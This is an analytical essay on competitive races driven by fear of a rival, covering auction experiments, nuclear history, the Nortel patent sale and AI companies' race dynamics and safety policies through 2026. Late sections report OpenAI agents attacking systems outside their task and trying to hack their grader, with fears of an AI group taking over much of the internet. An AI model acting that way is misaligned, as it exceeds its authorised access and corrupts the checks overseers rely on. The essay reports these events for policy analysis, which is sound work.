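About three-fifths of the overbidding in the second-price auction disappeared when bidders had no other person to hurt. The rest must have another cause, such as confusion or the pleasure of winning. In the bonus auction, average bids were close to the bidders' values against either opponent, although individual bids varied more.

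The design of an experiment may also affect how much spite appears. Most auction experiments have no human seller to receive the money, as Bartling, Gesche and Netzer (2025) point out in *Does the absence of human sellers bias bidding behavior in auction experiments?* If bidders are spiteful towards sellers too, they may be less willing to drive up the price when a real person would benefit. Experiments without a human seller could then exaggerate overbidding.

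An experimenter can separate these motives by changing one thing at a time. The table is based on the assumption that people enjoy beating a computer as much as beating a person.

| Change | Someone who fears the loss of money | Someone spiteful | Someone who enjoys winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer replaces the rival, but its victory costs just as much | Bids the same | Bids less | Bids the same |
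| The rival is still a person, but its victory costs nothing | Bids less | Bids the same | Bids the same |

The worried bidders in Chengdu come close to the second test. They usually stopped near their own values when bidding against each other, but went far above those values against the feared bidder. This is good evidence that they were responding to the harm. It does not rule out spite, because pushing up the price was riskier against another worried bidder, who might drop out at any moment once the price neared its own value.

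### The missing experiment

Participants in the auction and contest experiments had a rival to fear but made no safety choice. The race experiment added that choice but left out the feared rival. No experiment has yet varied the harm from a named rival's victory in a race where participants also make a safety choice.

A simple first experiment could test the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Two players each choose a safety level without knowing either player's capability. A player who wins safely gets 100 points, and both get nothing if there is a disaster. The experimenter varies what the loser gets when the rival wins safely. If capability and safety count equally towards winning, cutting the loser's payoff from 100 to 50 should not affect safety levels, while cutting it from 50 to 0 should halve them. If people instead became steadily less careful as the payoff fell, moderate fear of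 a rival's victory would be more dangerous than the model implies.

A second version could let a leader withdraw, as in the earlier example where it can win only with a safety level of 0.2 and the rival would be perfectly careful if left alone. The leader should then withdraw if it would get 50 points when the rival succeeds, but stay if it would get 10. The experimenter could give some leaders a computer rival to check whether leaders who stay when they should withdraw do so out of spite. The experimenter could also make the rival friendly but careless, to see whether people treat a reckless rival differently from a hostile one when both would reduce their payoff by the same amount.

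An experiment could test whether leaders keep racing because they fear a particular rival by adding a third player whose victory would harm nobody. Once the feared rival had left the race, a leader who was mainly afraid would ease off, while one who only wanted to win would race just as hard against the harmless player.

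## Historical and commercial cases

Governments and companies competing against feared rivals have had far more at stake than any laboratory volunteer. But researchers cannot rerun their decisions with a different rival, and much of the evidence about their motives comes from participants who had reasons to defend or regret what they did.

### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range (strategic) nuclear warheads and 2,500 short-range (tactical) ones were in Ukraine. Only Russia and the United States had more. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) describes the bargaining that followed, in which Pifer took part as an American diplomat.

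In their nuclear weapons model, Jehiel and colleagues emphasise the danger that Ukraine would sell to another country, and they mention interest from the Middle East. In Pifer's history, officials in Washington worried mainly that Ukraine would keep the weapons. Nobody there seriously expected a Ukrainian attack, but Secretary of State James Baker feared nuclear rivalries between Russia and its neighbours. Some American officials instead thought a Ukrainian nuclear force would be useful protection against a resurgent Russia. Baker's view prevailed, and Russia also wanted to be the only nuclear successor state. Lu's version of the model, in which the seller causes harm by keeping the item, therefore fits the case better than the original.

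The tactical warheads had gone to Russia by May 1992. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the strategic ones too. In exchange, Russia would give Ukraine reactor fuel worth as much as the uranium in them, and the United States would help pay to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers. Russia also promised in a private letter to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the tactical warheads. It kept this promise secret because other former Soviet republics might have demanded the same.

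The figures Jehiel and colleagues gave in 1996 can now be compared with later ones. The figures in the last column come from Pifer, except the cost of upkeep, which comes from United24 Media (2025).

| | 1996 paper | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First American pledge for dismantling | $175 million | At least $175 million |
| American aid in 1994 | $350 million for dismantling and $350 million in economic aid | $700 million planned for both |
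| Further American aid | An "extra present" of $200 million | $200 million in assistance for the 1995 fiscal year |
| Russian debt relief | About $900 million | $400–520 million |
| Yearly cost of keeping the weapons | Over $5 billion | Over $1 billion |

The American figures are correct, but the later dismantling money probably includes the first $175 million, so adding the two would count it twice. Smith and Talmazan (2018), in *Ukraine once gave up 5,000 nukes*, put the total American payment at half a billion dollars, perhaps because they leave out general economic aid. The Russian figure looks too high. Pifer's range covers only the uranium in the tactical warheads, but the other debt relief for weapons that he describes came in the late 1990s, after the 1996 paper.

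Most of these payments compensated Ukraine for materials or costs, not for the fear its weapons caused. Russian fuel and debt relief paid for uranium that had commercial value. American dismantling money covered costs that Ukraine would not otherwise have had to bear so soon, including, according to the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, housing for officers who had lost their jobs. Russia also later took some of the missiles and bombers in return for cancelling debt, which contradicts the model's assumption that the weapons were useless to both countries that paid. Fear probably had more effect on economic aid and diplomatic relations, which Washington tied to progress on the weapons. Leonid Kravchuk, Ukraine's president until 1994, later valued everything the country gave up at about $250 billion, according to UNIAN, but nobody had offered close to that much.

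Ukraine's threat to keep the nuclear weapons was weaker than it looked. Its soldiers guarded the warheads, but Russia had removed the firing devices from those in storage, and only the Russian president had the means to order a launch. Soon after independence, Ukrainian officers and officials studied what an independent nuclear force would require. They concluded that it would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, and that many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service life within the decade.

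The government did not publish this review. Pifer suggests it may have been protecting its bargaining position. Meanwhile, parliament voted 226 to 15 for a doctrine that claimed ownership of the weapons. In *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), Pifer recalls asking a former senior official whether the government and parliament had coordinated their positions. The official avoided the question. In Lu's model, a seller in this position wants to seem more dangerous than it is. Pifer thinks Washington's preoccupation with the weapons may have increased their bargaining value.

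### The promise that Ukraine got in return

In December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The American negotiators refused to promise military help. They had the other delegations confirm that the word "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian texts of the January agreement meant only "assurance". In *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre, 2026), Pifer says the Americans told Ukraine they would not send troops if Russia broke its word. The two sides never discussed in detail what they would do instead.

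Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia by June 1996 and destroyed its last missile silo in 2001. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, declined to attend the consultations that the Budapest Memorandum called for, and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

In the nuclear weapons model, the seller may break its word, but in this case one of the buyers, Russia, did. The exchange of warheads for fuel went fairly smoothly because the parties had divided it into stages. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and Russia was to send fuel containing 100 tons of uranium, so either could stop if the other did. The promise about borders, however, had to last indefinitely, and once the warheads had gone, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Leonid Kuchma, who signed the memorandum as Ukraine's president, told Averre that any new arrangement must specify exactly who will do what,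 and in which circumstances.

The fear that Ukraine would become a permanent nuclear power was probably exaggerated. Ukraine had declared in 1990 that it intended to be free of nuclear weapons, and Robin Möser, one of the contributors to the 2025 discussion, argues that only the terms and timing of disarmament were ever in doubt. A major Russian war against Ukraine was a more serious danger, but Mariana Budjeryn, whose history of the episode the contributors discuss, found no widespread worry about one in the early 1990s. Pifer thinks that Ukraine might have decided differently if its leaders had seriously expected an invasion.

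The invasion does not prove that Ukraine would have been safer with the weapons. The Belfer Center argues that Ukraine would have lost Western aid by keeping them, and that Russia might have attacked much earlier. The case is better evidence that payment can persuade a feared participant to give up a dangerous technology, and that a participant that disarms first needs a way to hold the others to promises that fall due later.

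### The German bomb that did not exist

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Several physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. The United States began a full-scale bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, in 1942. That year, the German authorities decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to be used in the war, and they did not start a comparable programme.

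The Allies could not know this. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. He later recalled telling an army officer that the United States would now not need to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

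Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project with the British team, drew the same conclusion as Goudsmit. In a 1985 article that Miller (2005) quotes, he explained that he had wanted the bomb for the "sole purpose" of deterring Germany from using one. He had doubts earlier, but in *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, he says he stayed because the Germans might still have found a shortcut. He resigned when he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project long before. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

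The same news could lead Rotblat to leave and the government to continue, because they placed different stand-alone values on an American bomb. Rotblat would have preferred that nobody had the bomb, so he had a reason to stay only while a German bomb seemed likely enough. A government that wanted the bomb for its own sake would have continued even if it was certain that Germany had none.

The American government had other reasons to want the bomb. It was also at war with Japan, and in May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed a Japanese fleet as a first target. By the end of the war the project had cost about $2 billion, which officials would have found hard to explain without a weapon to show for it. Some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. According to The Independent, Rotblat overheard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue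 the Soviet Union rather than Germany. Rotblat reported the remark many years later, but it is consistent with the 1954 testimony of General Leslie Groves, the project's director, that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start.

The scientists' reasons are harder to explain in this way, since many had joined because of Germany. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, said decades later that when Germany was defeated, he forgot to ask whether his original reason for joining still applied. Secrecy made it less likely that others would raise the question. According to a summary of an interview with Rotblat in the archive Digital Commonwealth, the American authorities told him not to discuss why he was leaving, so his departure could hardly persuade anyone else.

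The project also seemed to carry a risk of catastrophe for all sides. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but the physicists remained worried until the first test, according to Stafford and colleagues, who cite fear of a German bomb as part of the reason for accepting such risks. That fear can help explain why the United States started the project, but not why it went ahead with the test in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

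The Allied atomic bomb project is strong evidence that a mistaken fear can start a race and that the race can continue after the fear has gone. The decision to start may still have been reasonable, because in 1942 the Allies had good reason to think a German bomb was possible and no reliable way to rule it out.

### The decision to build a hydrogen bomb

A few years later, American intelligence made the opposite mistake. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American officials then had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb alone.

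The General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against developing the hydrogen bomb in October 1949. The eight members present thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all of them opposed the effort. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the weapon. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. They also thought that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could set an example by holding back.

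The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, preferred to make the promise depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. Inspectors would not be essential, because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance.

Supporters of the bomb thought the Soviet Union would build it whatever the United States did. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that moral arguments were unlikely to dissuade an atheist government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered it intolerable for an enemy to have the weapon if the United States did not. Senator Brien McMahon wrote that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got it first, but that an American lead would offer some chance of survival.

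An American hydrogen bomb would not stop the Soviet Union from building its own, although McMahon argued as if the bomb were a prize that only one side could win. Suppose the United States would suffer a harm of 10 from facing a Soviet hydrogen bomb if it had none of its own, and 8 if it had one. Building the bomb would then reduce the harm by 2, not 10. The committee's majority thought the reduction was close to zero because atomic bombs were already powerful enough for retaliation, while the Joint Chiefs thought it was very large. Their disagreement about Soviet intentions mattered less than it seemed, since the majority favoured restraint even if the Soviet Union went ahead.

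On 31 January 1950, Truman met his three senior advisers on the hydrogen bomb. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the issue, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When the advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. He announced the decision to go ahead the same day. Knowing that the Russians could build the bomb did not settle whether an American pledge not to build it might change what they would do, or how much worse off the United States would be if it waited for a Soviet test.

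The feared Soviet programme did exist. Andrei Sakharov had joined a Soviet group working on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, before Truman decided whether to build one. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and one comparable in design to the American weapons in November 1955.

Historians and participants still disagree about whether waiting would have been safe. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have held back until a Soviet test and still caught up without serious danger. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953, which supports the committee's claim that the country had another way to retaliate. Sakharov,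 however, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on with their own program either way.

Both could be right, since the United States may have been able to hold back safely even if the Soviet Union would not have done the same. It is impossible to tell from this case whether the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed would have worked, because the United States never offered it.

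### The Nortel patents

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, went bankrupt in 2009 and later put about 6,000 patents and patent applications up for sale. Many covered wireless technology, and smartphone companies were already suing one another over patents. In April 2011, Google made an opening bid of $900 million. Google said a large collection of patents would discourage others from suing it and help protect products such as Android, its smartphone operating system.

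The auction took place in June. Apple joined a consortium called Rockstar with Microsoft, Research In Motion (the maker of the BlackBerry), Ericsson, Sony and EMC. Google partnered with Intel. Rockstar won with a bid of $4.5 billion, five times Google's opening offer. Apple contributed about $2.6 billion of the winning bid.

Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, said in August that Microsoft and Apple had joined forces to keep Google from getting the patents. This is the clearest statement of a blocking motive, but it came from the losing bidder, and the winners did not describe their purchase that way.

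Some independent evidence supports Drummond's explanation. Microsoft already had a permanent, royalty-free licence to Nortel's patents, so it did not need to own them to use the technology. But it had complained to the bankruptcy court that the terms of the sale might end existing licences, a risk that gave it a defensive reason to take part. In 2013, Rockstar sued Google and several makers of Android phones. The lawsuits show that Google had reason to fear Rockstar's victory, but not how much Rockstar had paid to keep Google from winning.

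An opening bid in a bankruptcy sale sets a minimum and may be well below what the bidder would finally pay. Google, for instance, later raised its bid to about $3.14 billion. In an open auction, the final price also depends on how high the losing side is willing to bid, so the $4.5 billion partly reflects Google's determination.

Shared use of the patents could explain the winning bid even if no member of the consortium cared whether Google won. Several companies can use the same patent at once, so a consortium can bid the sum of what a licence is worth to each member. Six companies that each valued a licence at $750 million could together pay $4.5 billion.

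In December 2014, Rockstar agreed to sell about 4,000 of the patents for $900 million to RPX, a company that buys patents to protect its clients from lawsuits. Google was among the companies that received licences. The price was about $225,000 per patent, while Rockstar had paid an average of $750,000. The difference might include a premium paid to block Google, but the members had already kept about 2,000 patents, presumably the ones they most wanted, and a Supreme Court ruling earlier that year had made many software patents easier to challenge.

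Blocking probably contributed to the price, but these facts do not show by how much. If the aim was to block Google, it had little effect, because in August 2011, less than seven weeks after the auction, Google agreed to pay $12.5 billion for Motorola Mobility, a phone maker that owned about 17,000 patents. As in Vickers's example of the two patents, closing one route was not enough to stop the rival from using another.

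The consortium avoided the problem in the auction models of each bidder waiting for someone else to outbid the rival. Apple and the other members shared the cost of outbidding Google. In February 2012, the US Department of Justice closed its antitrust investigation without blocking the arrangement, after Apple and Microsoft had made public commitments about how they would license patents essential to industry standards.

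### Whether the effort stopped when the fear changed

| Case | What happened to the fear | What happened to the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Disarmament removed it | Payments for dismantling ended as the work was completed |
| Atomic bomb | Evidence in late 1944 showed that it was wrong | The United States finished the bomb and used it against Japan |
| Hydrogen bomb | Soviet work confirmed it | Both countries built the weapon |
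| Nortel patents | Google obtained other patents | Rockstar sued in 2013 and sold most of its patents in 2014 |

The atomic bomb is the only case that gives a clear test of whether fear of a rival drove the work, because the fear that Germany would build one first proved wrong before the bomb was finished. Joseph Rotblat then left the project, which shows that this fear was the deciding reason for at least one participant. The project itself did not stop or slow down, because the government had several other reasons, and they were enough to keep it going.

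A participant that claims to be racing only because of a rival can make the claim easier to check by saying in advance what evidence would lead it to stop. It would also have to share that evidence with people who could act on it. Nothing suggests that the leaders of the Manhattan Project set such a condition.

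## What AI developers and governments say and do

OpenAI began with the fear that Google would develop AI first. In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known company aiming for AGI, in 2014. Altman, Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015.

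The message became public only after Musk sued OpenAI. Private letters are usually better evidence of motive than speeches, because the writer isn't trying to influence voters or regulators, but Altman was trying to influence Musk, who already feared DeepMind. Early in 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be very bad news.

Altman compared a win for OpenAI with a win for Google, so his argument relies on the preemption incentive, the motive to win in order to keep a rival from winning. That incentive applies at full strength only if the rival would otherwise be certain to win. Altman in effect assumed that Google would be, but gave no reason.

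OpenAI's founders soon feared one another as well. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his worry about an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, but that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could make him a dictator too. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Counting OpenAI, the attempt to keep one company from winning ended with three more companies in the race.

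### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018, OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The promise applies only if the rival that is ahead is "value-aligned", which rules out a hostile one, and "safety-conscious", which rules out a reckless one. Under the earlier rule for withdrawing, letting a rival with a safety level of 0.9 win is worth 0.81 if enmity towards it is 0.1, but only 0.09 if enmity is 0.9.

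OpenAI's promise to stop and help covers the case where it is the laggard, which is where such a promise could do the most good. If the leader knew the laggard would stop and help, it could take full precautions instead of cutting corners to stay ahead.

OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, but this would let the leading project slow down only if it knew in advance that it qualified. The Charter doesn't name any acceptable project, set a test for one or appoint an outside judge. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and would do so when OpenAI had the most to lose by saying yes.

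The promise in OpenAI's Charter had not taken the company out of the race by the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI launched a range of products, including a personal assistant. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). TIME reported in *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that Altman expected the first AGI during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. On that timetable, the Charter's two-year trigger is close.

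It is hard to say which project would trigger the promise. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so when one of them has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, the others probably do too. A company that is three months behind can reasonably think it could still win. The promise suits a race with a clear leader, but a leader most needs its rivals to hold back when the race is close.

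### Safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies also publish rules about which safeguards they will apply as their systems become more dangerous. All three documents below allowed a company to do less if others did less.

| Document | What would have to happen | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a system with high-risk capabilities and without comparable safeguards | Relax its own safeguards in that area |
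| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires of itself |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt its own protocols |

OpenAI attached the strictest conditions. It had to confirm that the other release had happened, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. If two companies followed the last condition, neither could become less protective than the other. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said only that its adoption of the protocols might depend on what others did.

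Anthropic's exception originally depended on the rival's identity. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, the company imagined loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, any careless developer could trigger the exception.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, but this promise lapses when the race is close.

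The usual argument for such exceptions is that a company adds little risk once a rival has created it. This argument is most plausible for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unprotected system, so a second may make little difference.

It is less plausible for accidents, because each system that might escape control adds another chance of disaster. Suppose a rival's system has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster and a company's careless system would have an independent 10 percent chance. Releasing the company's system raises the total risk from 50 to 55 percent, so the rival's recklessness halves the risk the company adds, from 10 percentage points to 5, but does not remove it.

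### What Washington and Beijing say

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its introduction calls the race "America's to win" and presents the plan as a way to achieve the president's vision of global dominance in AI. This language doesn't show whether the administration wants dominance because it fears China or because it wants the power for itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the administration has also cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate.

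Other Americans have said similar things. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of policies that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. Meta would gain from policies that speed up American innovation even if China posed no threat.

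Chinese official documents are also ambitious, but they describe a different goal. In 2017, the State Council said that China should become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through the economy and sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Neither plan sets a date for superintelligence. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

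Li's proposal is weak evidence of restraint, because a country that is behind has an interest in sharing. Published plans also cannot rule out a secret programme. But the argument for racing without restraint depends on the claim that China is certain to race to superintelligence whatever the United States does, and the published plans do not support that claim.

The two governments have also cooperated on a small measure. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can reduce the danger from a reckless rival because each side learns about the other's accidents, but it does little to reduce the danger from a hostile one.

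### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, so he wanted the United States to compete hard and stay well ahead of China. He argued that a "healthy lead" would also help with safety, because the United States could give up part of it to spend more time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

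The argument is for going fast now in order to slow down later. It works if the lead is longer than the extra time that safety work takes, and if the leader is willing to give up that much of it. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead. If it halved its pace while China continued at full speed, its lead would shrink to three months after a year and disappear after 18 months.

Before Aschenbrenner's essays, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh objected in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is itself dangerous, because it can encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely even if no race has begun. A government that hurries because it expects its rival to race may also convince the rival to race.

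Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* disputes the value of winning the race. Besides the risk of war described earlier, they warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the winning country. Aschenbrenner's fear of totalitarian rule is therefore a reason to worry about any winner, including the United States, and it favours an American victory only to the extent that American institutions would restrain whoever controlled the system.

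In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a lead would last or improve safety. A race takes time and money away from safety research, and its secrecy makes public debate harder. Spies could steal the leader's discoveries. If a rival can copy a system soon after it is completed, racing reduces safety margins without producing a lead the developer can use.

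Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum extended the argument with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack before the United States has superintelligence. China must then accept an American safety regime, or its government must fall without more harm to the United States than the country can bear. The plan also requires the US government to care about safety once it is ahead, and they argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. A government with so little concern would keep its lead instead of using the extra time for safety work.

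The three also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote ÓhÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which the three compare to groups in earlier arms races that had privileged information and something to gain from exaggerating a foreign threat.

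A threat can be real even if some people have an interest in exaggerating it. Many of the Allies sincerely feared a German bomb that did not exist, and American intelligence later underestimated the Soviet Union. The paper's stronger point is that the United States can make the fear come true, because China may feel compelled to race if it hears often enough that it is in a race.

A simulation in Paris showed how this might happen. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a competition for AGI. The American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this raised the odds that China would invade Taiwan, whose factories make the most advanced chips. According to TIME, each team believed that AGI would bring enormous power and feared what the other would do with it. The players had nothing real at stake, so the exercise shows only that the mechanism is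 plausible.

### The proposals to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter, and Altman said the same day that it might be necessary to pace AI development, according to the economics blog Noahpinion.

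The letter asked for the option of slowing down, and a company loses much less by having that option than by using it. Anthropic took a similar position when it said that AI companies, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Supporting a coordinated slowdown doesn't require a company to give anything up until its rivals agree to one.

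In January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of even substantially slowing AI was untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going. But in September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow how quickly they made their models more capable.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar aims could take over much of the internet. He wanted every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

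The race models disagree about warning shots like this one. At least one developer responded by publicly asking for restraint, which also showed its rivals that the accident had frightened it. Neither of his reasons involved China's position in the race, so this was not an example of a company easing off because it feared a rival less.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
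- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law made coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The first step makes it easier to check whether a company keeps its promises, and the second addresses the race between American companies. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers time while preserving their commercial positions and the United States' lead. If every company slowed equally, their commercial positions would be preserved, but this would not ensure that the United States kept its lead unless China also slowed or something else held it back. Amodei therefore also wanted to keep restrictions on chip exports.

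### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that the president now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

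- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord mentions possible future laws but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

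None of the four layers limits speed, and Gan's model predicts that such an accord will not slow the race. If companies later agreed to a speed limit, each would want proof that the others were keeping to it, and outside evaluators' audits could provide it. Regular meetings could also help companies agree on a common pace, if the law allowed it.

The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reports, whereas David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety, although it was still raising money privately.

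### Why Amodei rejects a pause

In November, Amodei published an outline for American legislation. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside every leading company, and government power to block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposed a 60- to 90-day waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one.

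Amodei still opposed a general pause. He gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Only the first of these reasons concerns a rival. The other two would be reasons to build AI even if nobody else were trying, so by his own account Anthropic has a positive stand-alone incentive. His fear of authoritarian states can explain why he does not want to wait long, but it only partly explains why his company builds AI.

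Amodei also denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says it also works to some extent for a company that is behind, which weakens the argument for leading. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are inadequate.

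Sacks attacked the November plan from the opposite side. Axios reported in December that he had called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. On this view, a large company is using fear of disaster as an excuse to burden smaller competitors.

Some details of the plan count against this charge. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company that wanted protection from regulation would normally ask for the opposite. The power to block training would also affect frontier companies first, including Anthropic. But large companies can usually afford audits more easily than small ones, so the plan could help Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere.

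### What a six-week delay costs

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

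Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. If China were the only competitor, Anthropic could delay for much longer. American competitors therefore seem to limit its caution more than China does, although the usual argument against slowing down is about China.

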